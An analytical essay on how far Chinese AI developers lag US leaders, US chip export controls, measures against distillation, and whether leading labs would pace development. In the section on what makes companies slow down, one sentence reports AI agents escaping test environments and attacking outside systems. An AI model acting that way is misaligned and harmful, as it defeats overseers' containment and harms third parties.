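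Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, a follower spends $100 million, and new methods then make training ten times cheaper. The follower can now build the leader's original model, but the leader can build one that would previously have cost $10 billion, so the follower is still behind. This assumes that both get the new methods at once and keep their budgets constant. In practice, leaders have raised their spending and can keep some methods secret, which tends to widen the gap.

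Followers do catch up if a technology's performance reaches its limit. By the early 2000s, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so further efficiency gains were of little use to the leaders but let others reach the same accuracy.

Thompson expects something similar for AI in general. In his model, one developer spends $1,000 a year on training, while another starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. The performance gap grows at first but starts to shrink within a few years, because each increase in compute improves performance less than the one before. How much the remaining gap matters in practice depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues point out that in a direct contest, such as automated stock trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal.

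The difference in cost can also grow while the lag stays the same. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, and that matching the previous frontier costs about a fortieth of that if a developer starts from an open-weight model and uses distillation and reinforcement learning. Matsuoka projects that by 2030 a frontier run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion, and matching the previous frontier about $5 million. These figures are scenarios rather than measurements, and they cover the cost of matching the previous frontier, not of reproducing the new model.

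### How far behind followers are now

On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's general index, with a score of 337 compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Most other recent estimates of the lag are longer.

Epoch AI used its own general index in a separate analysis in May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* combined 17 tests and measured how long open models took to reach each score a closed model had reached. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how far open models lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

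| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
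| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the 17-test analysis gave much the same result for Chinese models alone. However, some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, keep their best models closed, so the lag of open-weight models may slightly overstate China's lag.

It is unclear whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rose from three months, for 2023 to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. In the 17-test analysis, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025, but it had not yet tested an open model against the closed models that made a large jump in April 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on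 a US-UK government hacking test on which top American models averaged 76.2%.

Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train on the published questions or very similar ones, which would explain why the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests. The gap may be even wider in everyday work, because large closed labs have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. Leaders also have unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

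Other errors can make Chinese models look further behind than they are. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes work less well than the originals. OpenAI also had access to questions from one of the private tests, which may have raised its scores.

Short lags suggest followers start work before the leader's model is available. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months, even for a company that knows exactly what to do. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro only 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. It could have used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stages of training, but it must have done most of the work earlier, just as the drug companies with follow-on drugs already had them in trials when the first drug won approval. Restricting access to Fable 5.1 would have affected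 only those last stages.

### How AI compares with other industries

Copying looks much cheaper in AI than in the industries Mansfield studied, where it cost on average 65% as much as inventing, although the AI figures measure different things.

| Follower and leader | What the ratio compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B and GPT-3 | All computing costs | 0.12 |
| RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 | Training operations, for a less accurate copy | 0.47 |
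| DeepSeek-R1 and o1 | Training operations, with a guess for o1 | 0.10 |
| Previous and new frontier, 2026 | Training costs, for a less capable model | 0.025 |
| Mansfield's 48 products | All costs of reaching the market | 0.65 |

Mansfield's average includes the cost of factories and marketing, on which a copier saves little. The AI ratios cover only the computing used for development, and sometimes only the final training run, which is where a later developer saves most.

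Adding staff and deployment costs brings the GPT-3 figures closer to Mansfield's definition. Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical project of this kind spent $1.7 million on staff, and that the largest practical deployment of such a model would cost $2.6 million in computing. If both companies paid these amounts, Meta's total would be $10.3 million and OpenAI's $53.3 million, a ratio of 0.19, which is still far below Mansfield's average.

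The adjustment is probably too small for today's models. The deployment estimate dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and more than a billion people now use AI. A follower that trains a model cheaply may still need enormous numbers of chips to serve customers on that scale.

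## US restrictions on Chinese AI developers, 2022–2026

An AI developer trying to catch up needs advanced chips, but it needs fewer if it can train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The US government has restricted Chinese companies' access to these chips since October 2022, and in 2026 it joined American AI companies in trying to stop distillation. Unlike the chip controls, most of the measures against distillation are not law.

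### Chip exports since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused to grant one. It also restricted exports of the machines used to make such chips. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim was to limit the compute Chinese companies could obtain for frontier AI.

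Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that stayed within the limits. One of them, the H800, calculated about as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later BIS revised the limits to cover these versions. The revision took effect on November 17, 2023, and also required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

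The US has since both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the rule also covered the parameters of closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later.

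In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now judges each application separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exports under these licenses may not exceed half the computing performance that US customers receive, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

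None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a license to buy the chips, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May, but the company could use identical chips in someone else's data center.

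### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this kind of renting. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

The rule applies to chip suppliers, not to the Chinese companies that rent the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts this at about 750 H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. Data centers that operate as a single network count as one.

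According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that do not may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model parameters.

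A company that stays below the threshold can still train a substantial model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in a little under two months. With 750 such chips, the same training run would take about five months. But the leading Chinese developers are now building much larger models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, has designed its next model with about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion in V3.

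### Measures against distillation

Distillation is not illegal in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that copyright, patent and trade secret law all fit distillation poorly, because the distiller usually receives only the kind of answers any customer could get. A distiller is more likely to break the law by using false identities to regain access after a company has cut it off.

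Companies made most of the early accusations. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

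On April 23 the White House released a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them develop defenses and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It imposes no penalties, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The bill would require the government to identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. Officials would then have to decide whether to restrict exports to those companies, and the president could also freeze their property.

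The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate bill from October that would have the government write guidance on countering distillation.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running such campaigns. It also advised American companies to watch for suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training.

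| Measure | What it forbids | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, since October 2022 | Exporting advanced AI chips to China, or to Chinese companies elsewhere, without a license | Law |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Supplying chips without a license to data centers that provide Chinese companies with compute above the threshold | Law, though BIS may revise it after public comments |
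| AI companies' terms of service | Using a model's answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions | Contract |
| White House memorandum, April 2026 | Nothing | Statement of policy |
| H.R. 8283 | Nothing yet; would allow sanctions on named companies | Bill |
| Agency advisory, September 2026 | Nothing | Voluntary advice |

In practice, the AI companies' own safeguards are the main restriction on distillation. The companies have been slow to coordinate these safeguards. Just Security reports that companies share little information about suspected distillers because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

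### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

CNAS concludes that export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. A lack of money also contributes, because MiniMax and Z.AI could not have matched Anthropic's 2025 compute budget even if they had been free to buy any chip.

The clearest reports of delay came in November 2026, when Z.AI missed that month's planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

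| Reported effect | Who reported it | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Two unnamed people | Observed |
| Safeguards against distillation were partly to blame | One of them | Observed |
| The remote-access rule could push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later | One of them | Forecast |
| Safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work | One unnamed person | Observed |
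| Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | Unnamed people | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all overseas compute |
| Chinese developers turned to Google's models | Unnamed people | Observed |

Most of these claims come from a single Reuters story, which The Business Times published and several other outlets summarized, so the repeated coverage adds little evidence. Z.AI and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. People at a company that has missed a deadline may also prefer to blame American restrictions for problems they caused themselves. But Z.AI's missed date is consistent with their account.

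The forecast for Moonshot describes an extreme case in which the company loses all overseas compute, while the new rule only requires licenses above a threshold. In that case, Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, would arrive around mid-2027. K3 was about three months behind when it came out, so if K4 would otherwise have had the same lag, a six-month delay would put it about nine months behind.

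Moonshot has reportedly tried harder to rent chips in Europe and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*), though the rule covers European data centers too. Z.AI is less exposed to the rule because it has partly switched on a data center of its own that uses Chinese chips.

Chinese developers have apparently also found substitutes for the models they distill. The Information, citing its own unnamed sources, reports in *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* that many Chinese companies turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened access. Reuters heard that Moonshot had also begun using Meta's models. Google's best model was about as capable as Anthropic's and OpenAI's in October, so a follower that switched to Gemini would have lost little. Safeguards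 at Anthropic and OpenAI may mainly redirect followers until Google adopts them too.

The lag measured so far does not show a slowdown. Moonshot was closer to the frontier when it released K3.1 Pro in November than when it released K3 in July. But developing a model takes months, so safeguards introduced in the summer or autumn may affect only the next generation of models.

### How much did Kimi K3 owe to distillation?

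Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and claimed it performed about as well as the best American models. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and threatened sanctions. On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The White House also said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

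Chinese officials reject the claim that distillation is theft. In talks with the Commerce Department that month, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations in the spring, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

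Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles Fable's. This suggests that K3's training data contained Claude's answers, though some could have come from text that other people had posted online. These signs do not show how many answers the data contained or how much they improved the model.

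The dates also limit what K3 could have gained from Fable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training, as with K3.1 Pro. The September advisory lists many older American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, and the company could have learned from those for longer.

K3 also did not reproduce everything the American models could do. The joint US-UK assessment put it about six months behind in hacking ability. Kratsios had conceded in April that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also argued that their abilities might not last as defenses improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

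### The wider dispute over distillation

The three agencies behind the September advisory went much further, calling distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement." A US official told Reuters distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers instead described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

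Some of the advisory's details do not support its conclusion. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They could have helped train later versions, but not the original V3 and R1.

Sokhansanj also uses DeepSeek to question how much distillation matters. Of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, about 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. DeepSeek was one of China's strongest developers but accounted for less than 1% of the total. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models. Constantin reports that by September Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times the February figure.

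CNAS argues that Chinese companies would not run such large campaigns unless they were useful. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large. Based on the earlier estimate for MiniMax, answers are cheap enough that an AI company might pay for them even if they brought only a modest improvement.

A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing Chinese and American models from the outside is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in mathematics and programming, which may be because these skills are easier to distill or because developers focused on them for profit.

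The two sides may also be answering different questions. Suppose a follower could score 300 points on a test without distillation and 330 with it, while the leader scores 360. Distillation halves the gap, from 60 points to 30, but accounts for only 9% of the follower's score. A US official could call it the main reason the gap narrowed, and the follower's engineers could truthfully say that most of the model was their own work.

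Fedasiuk (2026) concludes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that stopping distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and thinks Moonshot did its own work on teams of cooperating AI agents. Sokhansanj thinks nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes, and wants the government to find out before it restricts anything beyond fraudulent access.

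Z.AI's delay is some evidence for Fedasiuk's view, since better safeguards reportedly slowed the company's work on GLM-5.5 without ending it. But the safeguards and the remote-access rule arrived within months of each other, so it will be hard to tell which caused any further delays.

### Did the controls make China innovate more?

Critics argue that the chip controls backfire by pushing Chinese companies to design their own chips and find methods that need less compute. The controls have backfired only if Chinese AI is now more advanced than it would have been with free access to American chips, which extra effort by Chinese companies would not prove on its own.

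Some of China's effort to develop its own chips would have happened without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before the US government restricted the company and four years before the chip controls. Economists can estimate the effect of the controls by comparing restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones. If research spending rose from 100 to 150 at the restricted companies and from 100 to 140 at the others, the controls would account for 10 of the 50-point increase. This estimate would be too low if the unrestricted companies had also spent more because they expected to be restricted next.

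Chinese firms can do more research without progressing faster. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) used patents to measure how far Chinese and US technologies had diverged. Where they had diverged more, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market values. One would expect this if firms were reinventing things they could no longer easily get from abroad. But this is a correlation across many technologies, and US export controls were only one possible cause of the divergence.

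The controls have probably helped Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but the behavior of Chinese AI companies also suggests a shortage of good local chips. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had little reason to rent them if it could have bought enough equally good chips at home.

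McGuire argues that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and almost all the specialized chips that can run it come from American firms. Stricter controls may reduce that dependence. Moonshot's reported plan to approach Chinese chipmakers came shortly after the remote-access rule, so it is a better example of controls prompting efforts to replace American chips than Huawei's long-standing chip program.

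DeepSeek is the most common example of forced invention, and part of its work fits. Nvidia made the H800 only because of the export controls, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to keep these chips in use despite the slow connections between them. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s.

Other parts of DeepSeek's efficiency are harder to credit to the controls. V3 saves compute by using only a small share of its parameters for each token, a design that Google researchers had applied to very large models by 2021. American developers also look for cheaper methods, because compute is their largest expense. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

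A rough calculation shows how much extra invention the controls would have to prompt in order to backfire. Suppose they leave a company with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. At the historical rate cited earlier, better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year, so the company would need about 13 months of normal progress to make up the loss. To catch up within two years while its rivals also improved at the normal rate, it would have to make its training nearly five times as efficient each year. It would also have to keep its new methods from those rivals, but DeepSeek publishes many of its own.

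### The cost to American suppliers

Controls could also backfire by depriving American chip companies of money for research, as critics of CoCom had warned during the Cold War. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had placed under export controls. These suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and showed no sign of moving their business back to the United States or to friendly countries.

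But lower sales to China have not necessarily meant less research. Nvidia spent $7.3 billion on research in the fiscal year ending in January 2023, shortly after the first chip controls, and $12.9 billion two years later. Demand for AI chips grew so quickly elsewhere that the company could sell almost everything it made. Its research might have grown faster with free access to China, but the controls did not leave it short of money. They hurt more when Nvidia had already made chips that only Chinese customers wanted. The 2025 restriction on the H20 cost it $4.5 billion in unsold stock and related commitments.

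The remote-access rule will cost suppliers more if it takes effect when demand elsewhere is weaker. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but many things affect that price, and a 7% fall over a few weeks is weak evidence about any one of them. If Chinese customers leave, some of the chips they rented will become available to American AI companies.

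## Whether leading AI companies slow down when followers fall back

If the restrictions work and Chinese AI developers fall further behind, the leading American companies might invest more, because each new model would earn money for longer before a cheap competitor appeared. Or they might slow down, because nobody would be close behind them.

It is too early to observe whether leading AI companies will slow down when followers fall back. The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot date only from November 2026, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) only forecasts a lag of up to nine months.

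### Why a longer lead could speed up the frontier

The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in a June 2026 post that AI companies recover a large part of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, and that competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Ball was criticizing the US government for delaying releases. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action had made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. If a leader has about 95 days before a follower matches its model, as with Kimi K3, an 18-day shutdown uses up almost a fifth of that time.

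A faster follower also shortens this period, so restricting followers should raise what a leader earns from each model. That would make more expensive models worth building, like the $60 million product in the earlier example that paid off only with a 12-month lead.

Followers also limit what leaders can charge. Chinese open-weight models are far cheaper to use than American ones, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who could use either will choose Opus only if they think it is worth the extra $10 per million tokens of output.

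Cheaper rivals had not stopped Anthropic from growing by August. SemiAnalysis judged that month that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth, but many customers were evidently still willing to pay for Anthropic's models. Its revenue was by then running at more than $65 billion a year, though it might have earned even more without those rivals.

A longer lag would make followers' cheap models a weaker substitute for the leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader can, and a follower nine months behind can handle tasks about 20% as long.

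Some restrictions would also cost the leaders revenue, because a company that kept its best model from most buyers to prevent distillation would lose part of the income it was trying to protect. Ball pointed out that companies building $100 billion data centers expect to sell to the whole world, not to a hundred approved customers.

### The same argument in reverse

If protecting leaders increases their incentive to invest, making them easier to copy should reduce it. One recent proposal would use this effect to slow AI development. Whenever a company started using a new model for its own work, it would have to offer that model to researchers at rival companies too.

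Suppose company A has the best model for programming and company B has the best scientific data. Today A can use its programming model to build a better science model than B's, so B has to race to improve its own programming model. Under the proposed rule, B could combine A's programming model with its own data and build a better science model than A's. A would gain less from improving its programming model, and B could wait for A to do the work. If every company preferred to wait, AI's ability to build AI would improve more slowly.

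In terms of the inverted U, to slow progress the rule would have to make copying so easy that further copying reduces innovation, and nobody knows how easy that is. In the short run the rule would probably speed up progress, because lagging companies would get better tools. Companies would also still want strong programming models to sell to customers. A leader could try to evade the rule by charging rivals very high prices or giving them a weaker version.

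If the reasoning behind the proposal is right, restricting followers would speed leading companies up, because a leader that could keep the benefits of its best model to itself would have more reason to build AI that improves AI.

### How much the leaders race one another

Both predictions assume that Chinese followers strongly affect the leaders' decisions. But the leaders also have close competitors at home, as the release dates from mid-2026 show.

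| Model | Company | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 1 |

OpenAI released its rival to Fable 5 a week before Moonshot did. By October, OpenAI and Google were level with Anthropic, so a restriction that extended Moonshot's lag from three months to six would still have left Anthropic with two close rivals. The release dates show that the race was close, but not why a company released a model when it did.

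Compute spending supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Anthropic's compute budget was far larger than those of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap for OpenAI. The leaders would hardly have needed so much compute just to stay ahead of these two followers. But they also use compute to serve customers, so not all of this spending went toward advancing the frontier.

American companies restrict one another too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's programming tool. If rivalry among American companies sets the pace of frontier development, restricting only Chinese companies may neither speed it up nor slow it down much.

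### What makes companies slow down

Pacing would mean using much less compute to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this purpose. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to set up stronger rules.

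The case for restricting followers first is that a leader can slow down only if nobody is about to overtake it. In 2024, *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, argued that every month of lead matters for safety, because in a tight race each side abandons caution for fear that the other will win. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if the US has defended its lead in compute. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its competitors.

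Events in 2026 suggest that accidents can slow a company down even when its rivals are close. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. The best Chinese models were only a few months behind at the time, so a growing lead did not prompt these calls. But slowing down is harder than calling for it, and a longer lead might still make companies more likely to do it.

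### Would China slow down too?

American companies might not need a longer lead if slowing down also slowed their followers. mtslive points out a tension between two common claims, that Chinese companies owe their progress to copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. If copying explains most of China's progress, Chinese companies would soon have little left to copy after an American slowdown.

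Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American rules on pacing would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

The argument is weaker if Chinese companies make much of their progress themselves. mtslive acknowledges that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered, and would like someone to measure how much each foreign model draws on American ones.

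tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. They argue that what matters for pacing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not how large it is now.

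Some of the US-derived part would remain if American progress stopped. Smuggled chips would keep working, and Chinese engineers could keep using existing American models to write code. Distillation would lose its value sooner, because a student model gains less as it approaches its teacher's ability. Distillation also deserves particular attention, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer, because it may matter a lot and seems relatively fixable.

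### The argument from compute

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute. He estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument and puts the ratio at ten to one. Both estimates are too rough to show whether the advantage has shrunk.

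More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but doubling compute does not double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. This is consistent with speed growing with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9.

By that rule, the American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used 57%, it would be using twice the Chinese lab's compute and would do research about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. But a follower that also learns from the leader would progress faster than its own compute allows, so the American lab would have to do more than match its research speed to preserve the lead.

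Parrack also suggests that pacing might slow a company little or not at all, because a more careful company would avoid setbacks like OpenAI's. That is plausible for a mild slowdown. But under the square-root rule, cutting the share of compute used for capabilities from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of research. Over a year, the company would lose about six months of progress, probably more than it would save by avoiding setbacks.

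Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies shared nine units equally, each would have 2.25 units to China's one and would do research only 1.5 times as fast as China. Export controls might fail during the slowdown, which would shrink the American advantage. Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, because it cannot see China's unreleased models and could misjudge how far it can safely slow down.

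### How a six-month lag becomes a year

The economist Li Gan has built a model of how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The second part is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ (delta) of the gap each month.

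Suppose, as a simplified example, that the leader gains 10 points a month and the follower is 60 points, or six months, behind. The follower also gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion, so δ, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, is 8/60, or about 13%. The leader then stops advancing.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap (points) | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
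|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 19 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2 |

The follower takes about twelve months to catch up. It would have taken six if it had kept gaining 10 points a month, but it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The catch-up time is exactly ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. Here *u* is 4, which gives 12.1 months.

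If the leader slowed from 10 points a month to 5 instead of stopping, the gap would shrink toward 22.5 points, where the follower would also gain 5 points a month. American pacing would then slow both countries, as mtslive suggests. But if the leader slowed to less than 2 points a month, the follower would eventually overtake it through its own research. The faster a follower progresses through its own research, the less the leader can slow down without losing its lead.

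### What restrictions would add

In the example, halving either diffusion or the follower's own research when the leader stops increases the catch-up time from about 12 months to 16.5. The increase is smaller in Gan's full model, which also includes growing compute and AI that speeds up research, partly because some of the cuts are smaller.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
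| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

The two cuts to research represent chip restrictions, and the cut to diffusion represents better protection of algorithms. The table does not show which policy is better value, because Gan does not model what either would cost or whether it could be achieved.

Restrictions would do more if they began well before the leader stopped, because the gap would have time to widen. In the simplified example, halving diffusion while the leader kept gaining 10 points a month would widen the gap from 60 points toward 120. The follower would then be 12 months behind and need 24 months to catch up after the leader stopped. Halving the follower's own research instead would widen the gap only to 67.5 points, and catching up would take 17 months.

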